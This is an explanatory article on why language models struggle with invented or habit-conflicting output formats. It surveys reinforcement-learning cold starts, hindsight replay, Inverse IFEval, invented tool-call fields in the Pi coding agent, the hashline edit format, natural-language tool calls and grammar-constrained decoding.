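The best agents often avoided writing the difficult languages directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that generated the code. In one case, Opus wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed, then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed. When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4's 29 was still far more than the two problems it had solved from the documentation in one attempt, so repeated testing must have helped too.

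Describing the trick to weaker agents barely helped them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems with written advice, but it solved 64 with a small library of working Python helpers. The same library raised Claude Haiku 4.5's total only from 4 to 7.

Users could apply the same method to their own formats. A model that doesn't reliably place every tilde can write the tips as ordinary data, then write a few lines of Python to print them in the new notation. This works only if the model can run code and can turn the format's rules into a correct program.

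### Why reinforcement learning gets stuck

Reinforcement learning can make a rare output common, but the model has to produce that output first. GRPO, which the IF-RLVR recipe uses, samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

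Suppose a response earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. If one response in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, so a single success has a strong effect. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all 16 succeed, but then there is little left to learn.

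Several constraints together can cause this even when each is fairly easy. If a model meets each of five independent constraints half the time, a response meets all five with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A group of 16 responses then contains no success with probability (31/32)¹⁶, or about 60%. The next table extends the calculation.

| Responses that succeed | Groups of 16 without a success | Groups of 64 without a success |
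|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 (two constraints) | 1.0% | almost none |
| 1 in 8 (three constraints) | 11.8% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 16 (four constraints) | 35.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 32 (five constraints) | 60.2% | 13.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (a very unfamiliar format) | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Larger groups solve the problem for five constraints but use four times as much compute per prompt. They hardly help with a format that the model produces once in 10,000 tries. Real constraints are also rarely independent. For example, a short word limit makes it harder to fit in a list of keywords.

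A model can sometimes produce a new format before any training on it, because the training prompt usually describes the format. Chen and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text to put its reasoning and its answer in separate tags. It used the tags correctly 41.6% of the time before any training on them. At that rate, only about 1% of groups of eight responses, the size they used, would contain no success. Reinforcement learning alone raised the share to 96.7%. Training gets stuck less often when the model is already better at following descriptions in the prompt.

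### Supervised warm-up

When successes are too rare, developers can first fine-tune the model on examples of the format. This raises the success rate until groups contain both successes and failures. If the model cannot write these examples itself, they have to come from people, a stronger model or a program that converts ordinary answers into the format.

Fine-tuning can also tie a model to the format in the examples. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of warm-up with equal amounts of data, and tested each model on the format it had practiced and on a different one. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning learned the practiced format fastest but did poorly on the other. DPO started more slowly but generalized better, and DPO combined with a fine-tuning term generalized best.

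To compare the methods, the researchers combined the gain on the practiced format, G_in, and the gain on the other, G_out, in one number:

Γ = 5 · G_in · G_out / (4 · G_in + G_out)

The formula gives more weight to the gain on the unpracticed format. A model that gains 40 points on the practiced format and 10 on the unpracticed one scores about 12, while a model with those gains swapped scores 25.

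For the full method, the researchers built DPO pairs in which both responses had the right answer and only the format differed. They corrupted the tags in the rejected responses, for example by deleting them. After further reinforcement learning, the model warmed up on these pairs averaged 50.0 on five tests of reasoning about images, compared with 47.7 after a supervised warm-up. The model that had only a brief round of reinforcement learning and no warm-up averaged 47.9, so the supervised warm-up brought no overall benefit.

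This evidence comes from one model and one simple kind of format. The better warm-up also could not solve a true cold start, because its good examples came from a model that had already learned the tags through reinforcement learning.

### Partial credit and curricula

Partial credit for each constraint met, as in IF-RLVR, lets the model learn from groups in which no response meets every constraint. In the example with five constraints, the 16 responses will almost never all meet the same number, so the model can learn from nearly every group.

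A single reward for the whole response doesn't identify which constraints the response broke. Suppose one blog post about sleep meets the minimum word count but contains forbidden commas, and another has no commas but is too short. If they do equally well on everything else, they get the same reward, so the algorithm can't distinguish between the two mistakes. A response can even earn a higher reward than another while breaking a constraint that the other one meets, and training on the difference may teach the model to neglect that constraint.

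Partial credit also works less well for formats than for lists of separate constraints. A developer could reward the tildes and the curly brackets separately, but a program that reads the tips needs both. If the model never produces either, partial credit for the format is zero in every response, and its advantage vanishes as before.

A curriculum starts with easier prompts and adds difficulty as the model improves. Going from two constraints to five raises the share of groups without a success from 1% to 60%, so it makes sense to begin with two. For the tilde format, a developer might start with a single tip and no priorities. Someone has to judge what is easy, though, and a format whose parts all depend on each other may have no easy version. Staying with easy prompts also has a drawback, since IF-RLVR worked better with more constraints per prompt.

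### Hindsight instruction Replay

A response that fails one instruction may fully satisfy a different one. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), which adapts a 2017 technique for robots and other agents. That technique treats the state an agent reached as if it had been the goal.

Each training step has four parts:

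1. The model writes six responses to an instruction. A response earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
2. The algorithm selects two of the failed responses, and generates more if there are fewer than two.
3. It rewrites the instruction for each selected response by deleting the constraints that the response broke. The response now earns 1.
4. The model trains on the original and the rewritten pairs together, with an algorithm adapted from Reinforce++, a relative of GRPO.

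Suppose a model is told to write a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, no commas, the word "pillow" three times, a title in double angle brackets and a question at the end. One response has 430 words, uses "pillow" three times and formats the title correctly, but it gets no reward because it contains commas and ends with a statement. HiR then pairs the same response with a new instruction that contains only the length, "pillow" and title requirements, and gives it the full reward.

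Training now makes this text more likely after the new instruction and less likely after the original one. The two instructions differ only in the ban on commas and the closing question, so the contrast isolates the two constraints the response missed. A partial-credit score of 3 out of 5 would not have shown which ones they were.

To select failures, HiR ranks each response y by

F(y) = F_div(y) + λ · F_int(y)

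F_int is the share of constraints met. F_div is the response's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was while writing it. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per step, doubling about every 14 steps. Training therefore favors unusual attempts early on and responses that narrowly miss meeting every constraint later.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three small models on 16,000 instructions with more than five constraints each. The table shows the percentage of IFBench prompts on which each model met every constraint.

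| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 26.2 | 29.9 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5's responses | 24.8 | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| DPO | 22.1 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | 25.3 | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 26.6 | 31.6 | 36.9 |
| Replay of randomly chosen failures | 28.2 | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| HiR | 30.4 | 35.8 | 40.5 |

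HiR beat partial credit by about four points, and kept roughly half of that lead with randomly chosen failures. Across seven tests and three models, it had the best score in 20 of 21 comparisons. On three tests of mathematics and knowledge, scores mostly stayed within about two points of their starting values.

The all-or-nothing reward did better than its reputation suggests, improving all three models and trailing partial credit by less than three points. HiR's scores are also not especially high. Qwen2.5 7B reached 45.9 to 54.8 on the same test when trained on IF-RLVR's much larger set of prompts. The training data included constraints from IFTrain, some of which resemble IFBench's, but this applies equally to every method trained on the same instructions.

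HiR suits a model that can meet each constraint some of the time but rarely all of them at once. It helps much less with a format the model never produces. For example, if no response contains a tilde, HiR removes the tilde requirement from every instruction it rewrites. The model may learn that plain text is wrong when the user asks for tildes, but it never gets a reward for using them.

### Formats invented while asking

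None of these training methods can help a user who makes up a format while typing a request. A warm-up needs examples and reinforcement learning needs a verifier, and neither exists yet for that format. Most users also can't change the model's weights, and by the time a developer had trained the model, the user might want a different format.

The model has to work out a new format from the prompt with the weights it already has. The user can add a few example lines or a grammar, and a model with tools can test its output. Constrained decoding can also enforce the syntax during generation if someone has written the grammar.

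Developers can still prepare a model by training it to read descriptions of many other formats. They could randomly generate grammars to define as many formats as they want, and build a parser from each grammar to check the model's output. The formats would probably have to differ in structure and not just in their symbols, because in the experiments on rewriting strings, practice with a single pattern of rule did not carry over to looser ones.

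## Requested formats that conflict with learned ones

The tilde format is difficult because models have not practiced it, but a format can also be difficult because they have practiced a different one. Any current model can write ten sleep tips as a single paragraph. But the responses that models learn from usually present tips as a list, so a user who asks for one paragraph may still get ten bullet points. The list is a learned habit, an output pattern that training made likely whether or not the user asks for it.

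A model that doesn't know a format tends to make varied mistakes, such as leaving out a tilde in one tip and misplacing the priority in the next. When a habit competes with the instruction, the mistakes tend to resemble the habit.

Training on varied formats should help a model follow an unfamiliar one, but training on lists can make lists harder to avoid. Suppose a model is 20 times as likely to start a list as a paragraph when it has no instruction about layout, and that adding "no lists" multiplies the odds of a paragraph by 100. The odds of a paragraph are then 100 to 20, so the model complies 83% of the time. If further training makes a list 200 times as likely as a paragraph, the same instruction leaves odds of 100 to 200, and the model complies 33% of the time.

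These numbers are invented, and the same training could also strengthen the effect of instructions. If "no lists" came to multiply the odds of compliance by 1,000, compliance would be back at 83%. So a model can get better at giving advice while getting worse at presenting it in an unusual format, but only if its habit of using the usual format grows faster than the effect of the instruction.

### Instructions that reverse the training

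*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow instructions that conflict with conventions learned in fine-tuning. The researchers had noticed that people who write example responses for fine-tuning follow an idealized style, with correct answers, a tidy layout and commented code. They listed such conventions and reversed them to create eight types of instruction.

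| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | A multiple-choice question whose four options are all wrong |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third |
| Code without comments | 198 | Write a database command with no comments and no text around it |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs |
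| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Two people run a 400-meter path at different speeds. How far does each run? |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Ask several questions about gemstones, cancel them all, then ask how many sides a triangle has |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answer from a passage that names the wrong author of a famous novel |

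Experts wrote the first questions of each type, language models generated more, and people reviewed the results. Half of the 1,012 questions are in English and half in Chinese. Language models also judge the responses. The judges' accuracy, measured against scores that human experts had verified, rose from 88% to 98% after the researchers chose a judge and a prompt for each type.

The next table shows English scores for some of the models, overall and on five of the eight types.

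| Model | Overall | No comments | Formatting | Typos | Wrong answers | Question correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 88.4 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 83.7 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 75.6 | 56.6 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 53.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67.2 | 80.1 | 47.5 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 54.2 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
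| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 35.7 | 21.9 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 72.0 | 30.3 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |

All of these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but only 15th on this test, which suggests that a model that follows ordinary constraints well won't necessarily follow ones that go against its habits.

The formatting scores are the most relevant here. In one published example, GPT-OSS-120B was told to describe at least 23 high-protein foods and strictly avoid bullet points, but it wrote a numbered list. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though a lenient reader might accept it because numbers aren't bullets.

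Models do sometimes follow a request that conflicts with a learned habit, however. Every model in the table left out comments at least 70% of the time when asked, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct did so most often, despite having the worst formatting score. Programmers probably ask for code without comments often enough that the training data includes examples, whereas few people forbid both lists and paragraph breaks.

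Some of the low scores have little to do with habits. Putting exactly three typos in a sentence requires counting, and Claude 4 Opus failed one such task by making four. The multiple-choice questions with no right option come with no instruction to point out the problem, so picking the closest option doesn't break any stated constraint.

The researchers conclude that reasoning helps, and the reasoning version of Qwen scored much higher on formatting. But on question correction it did much worse than the version without reasoning, as did a smaller Qwen model. The versions also differ in their post-training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning. A ByteDance model that can answer with or without reasoning provides a better comparison, and it did better overall with reasoning on. But Senthil Kumar found that reasoning made Qwen3 models worse at following rules such as "no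 commas", which also forbid something the model would normally write.

In another experiment, the researchers sampled 32 responses to each question and kept the best. Four of the five models tested this way scored around 90 or higher. The models can evidently produce most of the requested outputs but often write something more conventional instead. Judge error may explain part of the rise, since a judge that is wrong 2% of the time has 32 chances to pass a bad response.

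The researchers compare their test to an IQ test, whose puzzles are also unlike everyday problems. But a similar conflict can occur in ordinary work when a program requires a format that differs slightly from the one a model has learned.

### Invented fields in a file edit

Pi is an open-source coding agent, a program in which a language model reads and changes files. To change a file, the model sends its path and a list of edits, each with the exact old text and the new text. Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, reports that newer Claude models sometimes added a field that doesn't exist in Pi's schema, such as "requireUnique" here:

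```
{
  "path": "sleep.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "hours = 6",
      "newText": "hours = 8",
      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to retry. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last byte. Only the extra field was wrong, and its name kept changing. The names included "type", "id", "unique", "matchCase", "notes", "cost", "children" and "oldText2".

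Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were better at programming than older Claude models, but they made this mistake with the tool and the older models didn't. Ronacher writes that Opus 4.5 had adapted exceptionally well to other edit tools when it came out.

The mistake depended heavily on the conversation. It never appeared when Ronacher opened a new chat and asked for an edit. It appeared in some longer sessions in which the model read files, diagnosed a problem and then wrote an edit of several lines. Ronacher needed another user's transcripts to reproduce it. When Opus 4.8 continued that user's session, it failed about 20% of the time. That figure comes from a single session, chosen because it showed the problem, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

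Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the transcript halved the failure rate. Strict mode, which blocks tokens that would break the schema, eliminated the failures in Ronacher's runs. The OpenAI Codex models that Ronacher tried did not have the problem.

Ronacher suspects that training is the cause. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, has an edit tool with a flat schema of a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional "replace_all" setting. Ronacher found from the program's compressed code that its harness also tolerates mistakes. It accepts alternative field names, repairs broken characters and silently drops unknown fields.

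If Anthropic trains its models in this harness or a similar one, a call with an invented field still completes the task and earns the full reward. An algorithm such as GRPO would then give that call the same advantage as one without the field, so training would do little to discourage the model from inventing fields.

A harness that tolerates extra fields would explain why training doesn't remove them, but not why the model adds them. Ronacher guesses that the model has learned that an edit may include one optional setting. Pi's schema has no such setting, so the model makes up a name for it. Some names fit this idea, such as "requireUnique" and "matchCase", which sound like settings for how to search for the old text, much as "replace_all" is. Others, such as "cost" and "children", don't fit.

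The structure of Pi's schema may contribute too. As far as Ronacher can tell, Claude can write a simple text field as it is, but has to write a list of edits as JSON, where every quotation mark in the code needs a backslash before it and every line break becomes `\n`. The invented fields appear after hundreds of tokens of such text, when the model has to choose between a bracket that ends the edit and a comma that starts another field.

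### Reports and fixes since July

Anthropic's training environments aren't public, so outsiders can't check Ronacher's explanation directly. The reports that followed are anecdotal. On Hacker News, one developer estimated that Claude Fable, which Ronacher had not tested, failed in the same way on one in five or six edits. Another had seen some models occasionally use OpenAI Codex's patch format in tools meant for other formats, which looks like a similar habit. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI has described training its models to use this format well, and asks whether coding agents now need several edit tools so each model can use the one that suits it.

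Pi's developers first dealt with the problem by changing their harness's schema to allow invented fields in otherwise valid edits, according to the July release notes. In August, they added strict mode for Pi's standard tools as an experimental option.

A bug fixed in November may also have been a cause. Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Pi's notes, lists a fix for tool schemas that left out the rule forbidding extra arguments when Claude models were used with strict mode off. JSON Schema, the usual notation for describing a tool's inputs, allows extra fields unless the description rules them out. If Pi already had this flaw in July, Opus 4.8 was adding fields that its instructions did not prohibit.

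The flaw can't be the whole explanation, because the older models were given the same schema and added nothing. But it makes the mistake look more like a different guess about what was allowed than like disobedience. Another entry in Releasebot's copy shows how easily a fault in a harness can look like a fault in a model. Pi had been dropping parts of some tool descriptions, and Claude responded with wrong arguments, such as a string where the tool required an object.

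Information in the conversation can also correct such mistakes. When one Hacker News user made a tool's error messages explain the correct syntax, Claude still got the first call in each session wrong but got the rest right. If this is typical, one correction is enough to overcome the habit for that session.

### A newly invented format that worked

Despite Ronacher's case, models can work well with some edit tools they haven't trained on, as an earlier benchmark shows. In February 2026, Can Bölük's *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* compared three ways of editing files.

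OpenAI's Codex uses the patch format, in which the model writes the change in OpenAI's own variant of a diff, the usual notation for showing which lines of a file have changed. Claude Code and most other agents use the replace format, in which the model copies the exact text it wants to change and then writes the new version. The harness rejects a replace edit if a single space in the copied text is wrong or if that text occurs more than once in the file.

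Bölük invented the third format, hashline. Whenever the model reads a file, each line comes with its number and a short code computed from its content:

```
1:a3|def slept_enough(hours):
2:f1|    return hours > 6
```

To change the second line, the model refers to 2:f1 and writes the new line, without repeating the old one. If the file has changed in the meantime, the codes usually no longer match, and the harness rejects the edit.

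For the test, a program introduced small bugs into files from the React codebase, such as a deleted check or a swapped operator. Each model got a plain-English description of the bug and had to restore the file. Bölük ran 16 models on 180 tasks, three times each.

The patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Grok 4 failed to produce a valid patch 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7 46.2%. Hashline matched or beat the replace format for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1 fixed only 6.7% of the bugs with patches but 68.3% with hashline, so it evidently could fix most of the bugs but couldn't express the fixes in the patch format. Grok 4 Fast's output shrank by 61% with hashline because it no longer made repeated attempts.

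No model could have been trained on hashline before Bölük invented it, so novelty alone doesn't make a format fail. Its parts are familiar, though, because many programs print line numbers in front of text. Hashline is also easier to use, because the model only has to copy a short code instead of whole lines.

Hashline's advantage over the replace format is less certain. The developer nwyin later compared the two in *Hashline vs Replace*, using three models and three programming languages, with 20 tasks per language and one attempt at each. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with replace first and hashline second.

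| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 / 70 | 80 / 85 | 95 / 90 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65 / 50 | 75 / 70 | 45 / 55 |

Neither format was clearly better. One task is worth five points, so the differences in TypeScript and Rust are one or two tasks per model. The gap is larger in Python, where models solved 50 of 60 tasks with replace and 41 with hashline. Python marks program structure with indentation, which nwyin suggests may make edits by line number more error-prone.

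nwyin also points out that Bölük tested only JavaScript, and in a setup that reports type errors to the model so that it can try again. That feedback may have interacted with the format. But the later test left out the patch format, which had produced the worst results, so it doesn't contradict Bölük's main finding. It suggests that the choice matters less once both formats are reasonably easy for the model.

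Of 20 failed edits in the replace format, about eleven failed because the model "copied" text that didn't exist, about eight because it included line numbers that weren't part of the file, and only one because of a spacing mistake. Harnesses that tolerate small differences in spacing would have rescued at most one of these edits.

### Tool calls in plain language

If a model's habits come mostly from ordinary text, it might choose tools more accurately in plain language than in JSON. In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) tested this with ten models. The model listed every available tool and wrote YES or NO after each one, instead of sending a JSON call. A small program then read the list and ran the chosen tools.

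The tests covered a mental health assistant and customer service for a music venue. Each had 16 messages, such as one asking about a past purchase, and a response counted as correct only if it selected exactly the right tools. The researchers also reworded the prompts to check that the results didn't depend on the original wording. Across 6,400 trials, accuracy was 69.1% with JSON and 87.5% with plain language, a gain of 18.4 points. Models with public weights gained 26.1 points and closed models 10.6. Johnson and colleagues think closed models gained less because they had more training in structured tool calls.

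But the two conditions differed in more than format. The plain-language prompt told the model to think first and then consider every tool by name. Johnson and colleagues list this review of every tool as a possible reason for the gain, along with shorter prompts and fewer things to do at once. A cleaner test would also have included the same yes-or-no list in JSON.

*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, July 2026) reports a replication with 14 models and 8,560 trials. Plain language again did better, at 62.3% versus 47.4%. It also produced 51 errors that made a response unusable, compared with 755.

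Much of this advantage comes from two models. Mistral 7B, which had no built-in support for tool calls, failed in all 320 of its JSON trials, and a Qwen model failed in 307 of 320. Together they account for 83% of the JSON errors. Without them, the average gain per model falls from 12.5 points to 8.5.

Both studies tested the same seven models with JSON and plain language, using nearly the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

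| Model | JSON, 2025 study | Plain, 2025 study | JSON, 2026 study | Plain, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 92 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 72 | 82 | 59.4 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 95 | 69.7 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72 | 87 | 79.5 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 90 | 67.8 | 67.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 94 | 18.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 95 | 82.1 | 48.3 |

In the replication, plain language made almost no difference for GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7 points lower with it than with JSON. Somma and colleagues attribute such results to heavy training on structured tool calls, which would make JSON the more strongly learned format. This is plausible for GPT-5 but doesn't fit Gemini well, because Gemini's JSON score was almost the same in both studies while its plain-language score fell by nearly half. Some of Gemini's data were also missing. A problem with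 how the software ran Gemini or read its answers seems at least as likely an explanation as its training.

Claude Sonnet 4's result raises a similar doubt. The model had the largest gain in the replication, 43.1 points, but only because its JSON score was 18.8 instead of 85. Somma and colleagues suggest that the way their software connected to the model may have caused the low score. Kimi K2's gain of about 50 points in the first study disappeared in the second.

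The more stable results, such as DeepSeek-V3's gains of 17 and 20 points, suggest that plain language can help some models choose tools. Neither study included a model newer than 2025, so they don't show whether plain language would help current frontier models. Both studies also used only tools that take no arguments. A YES isn't enough for a file edit, which also needs the exact text to change.

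### Separating the possible causes

Mistral 7B's failures were most likely due to an unfamiliar format, since it lacked built-in support for tool calls but chose the right tools 39.4% of the time in plain language. Grok 4's and GLM-4.7's failed patches may have the same cause, if those models had been trained on little of OpenAI's format. But hashline was at least as new to them, so unfamiliarity can only partly explain the failed patches.

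Difficulty with exact copying would explain why hashline helped the weakest models most. It also fits nwyin's failed edits, most of which contained text that wasn't in the file. It can't explain the invented fields in Pi, where the copied text was perfect.

A competing habit best explains the low formatting scores on *Inverse IFEval*, because the models could usually produce a compliant response given 32 attempts. For Pi, the strongest evidence of a competing habit is that the newer models did worse. If the schema had merely been unfamiliar, more capable models should have handled it at least as well as older ones.

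The evidence that escaping and nesting cause the mistake is weaker. The invented fields came right after long escaped text, but the models had escaped that text correctly, and older models did so too without inventing fields. A complicated structure may make a model more likely to follow a learned habit, without being enough to cause the mistake alone.

A developer could test these explanations for Pi by changing one feature of the schema at a time. If Ronacher is right about the habit, allowing a "replace_all" setting in each edit should eliminate most of the invented names. If nesting is the main problem, a flat schema should help even with field names that Claude Code doesn't use. Strict mode can't distinguish between the explanations, because it blocks the extra fields whatever causes them.

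## Enforcing a format while the text is generated

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format at each step of generation. A model that often misplaces a tilde can therefore still write a perfectly formatted list. Because the method relies on a written grammar instead of training, it works even for a newly invented format.

### How the decoder blocks tokens

To enforce the tilde format, in which a priority from 1 to 3 follows each sleep tip, the software goes through these steps:

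1. Before generation, it compiles the grammar into a parser, a program that tracks what may come next.
2. After each token, the parser updates its state. After `~Keep the bedroom dark~{`, for example, the grammar allows only 1, 2 or 3.
3. The software masks all other tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. If the model gave 0.02 to "1", 0.01 each to "2" and "3", and the rest to words such as "high", the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.
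5. The decoder samples a token from these probabilities, and the process repeats from step 2.

With s for the text so far and p for the model's probabilities, the probability of the next token t becomes

q(t | s) = p(t | s) · valid(s, t) / Σ p(u | s) · valid(s, u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. The function valid is 1 if the text could still be completed to fit the grammar after that token, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore never reaches a point from which no valid ending exists, and it can choose the end token only when the list is complete. This guarantees correct syntax if generation finishes. But the model could also keep adding tips until it hits its token limit, which might cut off the last bracket.

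Tokens don't line up with the symbols of a grammar, which complicates enforcement. A model may have a single token for `~{`, or it may need three tokens for one keyword. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, a 2024 paper, found that handling this mismatch badly can significantly lower a model's accuracy. Most engines therefore also track progress within each symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written "bv" in a notation with the operators bvand, bvor and bvlshr. The parser still needs a complete operator, but a second component, the lexer, has already narrowed the choice to these three.

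### How blocking tokens can distort the answer

Suppose a form accepts only "New York" or "Boston", but the model's most likely answer is "New Orleans". The model gives "New" a probability of 0.9 and "Boston" 0.1. After "New", it gives "Orleans" 0.99 and "York" 0.01.

Without masking, the model would write "New" with probability 0.9 and then "York" with probability 0.01, so it would produce New York with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. It would produce Boston with probability 0.1. New York therefore makes up 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, of the model's valid answers. Masking raises that to 90%, because both first words are allowed, so the decoder picks "New" as often as the model would and then has to continue with "York".

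Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, describe what the decoder would need to know to avoid this. To match the model's own distribution over valid outputs, the probability of each next token should be proportional to

p(t | s) · c(s, t)

where c is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would end up with a valid output. In the example, c is 0.01 for "New" and 1 for "Boston". Masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1. Nobody can compute c exactly for a large model, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

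Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking Mistral's Mixtral model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. It complied about 90% of the time. They then enforced a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Compliance fell to 30%, because the model often began with 0 and then could not end with 1.

The distortion is small when the model already follows the format. If 98% of the continuations after "New" were valid, the correct share for that answer would be 89.8%, almost the same as the 90% that masking gives. Distortion is therefore likely to be worst with unfamiliar formats, where enforcement is also most useful. The simplest remedy in the example is to list the two allowed cities in the prompt, so that the model gives less probability to New Orleans.

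### Corrections and what they cost

The most direct correction is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid output. This gives exactly the right distribution, but it takes about nine attempts per answer in the cities example, and about 10,000 for a format that the model produces once in 10,000 tries.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, instead uses earlier samples to adjust later ones. The first sample uses ordinary masking. If it is New York, ASAp records that 99% of the probability after "New" went to a blocked token and lowers the weight of "New" from 0.9 to 0.009. The next sample then has only an 8% chance of being New York. With enough samples, the method provably converges to the model's own distribution over valid outputs, but a user who needs just one output gets no benefit.

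ASAp can also converge slowly. Using Mistral 7B, the researchers drew 2,000 samples with each method for each of 36 problems. On one programming problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times, while masking did so only 12 times. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363. Overall, the two methods solved nearly the same set of problems.

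Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training SHIM, a small model that estimates c from the candidate token and the states of the parser and lexer. For training data, they had Mistral 7B write 1,000 responses freely and labeled each by whether it fit the grammar. On 14 grammars for a programming task, one version of SHIM had an average divergence from the correct distribution of 0.038, compared with 0.165 for masking and 0.351 for ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples. That version took 2.5 seconds per output, while masking took 3.0 and ASAp took 16.6. Results on four database queries were more mixed, and masking came closest to the correct distribution on one of them.

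SHIM would be little help if none of the 1,000 free responses fit the grammar, because all the labels would be the same and there would be nothing to learn from. The study also measured only how closely the outputs matched the model's distribution, not whether they were better answers.

*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the model instead of the decoder. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its responses under the mask and earns a reward for each complete response. It can thus learn to avoid first tokens that lead to valid but poor answers. The mask should also help with the cold start in training, since even a model that never produces the format unaided gets valid responses to learn from. But the model might still need the mask after training.

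### Constraints that a decoder can and cannot enforce

A verifier only has to check a finished response, but constrained decoding needs a program that can determine whether an unfinished response can still be completed in a way that satisfies the constraint. This is easy to determine for many formats and counts.

Regular patterns, such as a date or a text entirely in lowercase, need only a fixed number of states. Context-free grammars also cover structures that can nest to any depth, such as brackets in JSON, because the parser keeps track of which brackets are still open. A counter can enforce a minimum length or exactly ten tips. If the text must have two questions for every five statements, a counter can allow the end token only when question marks and periods are in that ratio, but it can't ensure that the sentences ending in question marks are real questions.

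A grammar can't describe a friendly tone, a true statement or a relevant answer. A classifier could score each candidate token for friendliness, but it would have to judge unfinished sentences and would sometimes be wrong, so it couldn't guarantee a friendly tone. For program code, some properties of meaning can be enforced as well as syntax. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) mentions a system called ChopChop that does this.

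Constraints can also apply to only part of a response. Structural tags let a model write freely, switch to a tool call that must fit a schema, and then return to free text (Red Hat, 2025). The engine needs to detect where the tool call begins. Rémi Louf, who heads the structured-generation company dottxt, points out on the blog The Typical Set that each family of open models marks tool calls differently, so developers must work out the markers for each new family.

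### Limits in real systems

Commercial providers now build constrained decoding into their services, usually for JSON. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee that it fit the developer's schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* presents a replacement that does guarantee this. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, a GPT-4o model from August 2024 using the new feature followed the schema 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for a GPT-4 model from 2023. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of constrained decoding, because the models differ and OpenAI had also trained the newer one to understand complicated schemas.

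A guarantee is useful only if the engine accepts the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 10,000 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. The next table shows the percentage of schemas for which each system returned compliant output. The first three columns use a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's results.

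| Schemas | No enforcement | Guidance | XGrammar | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| GitHub, 10 to 30 fields | 65 | 86 | 79 | 29 |
| GitHub, 30 to 100 fields | 38 | 69 | 52 | 12 |
| GitHub, 100 to 500 fields | 13 | 41 | 28 | 9 |

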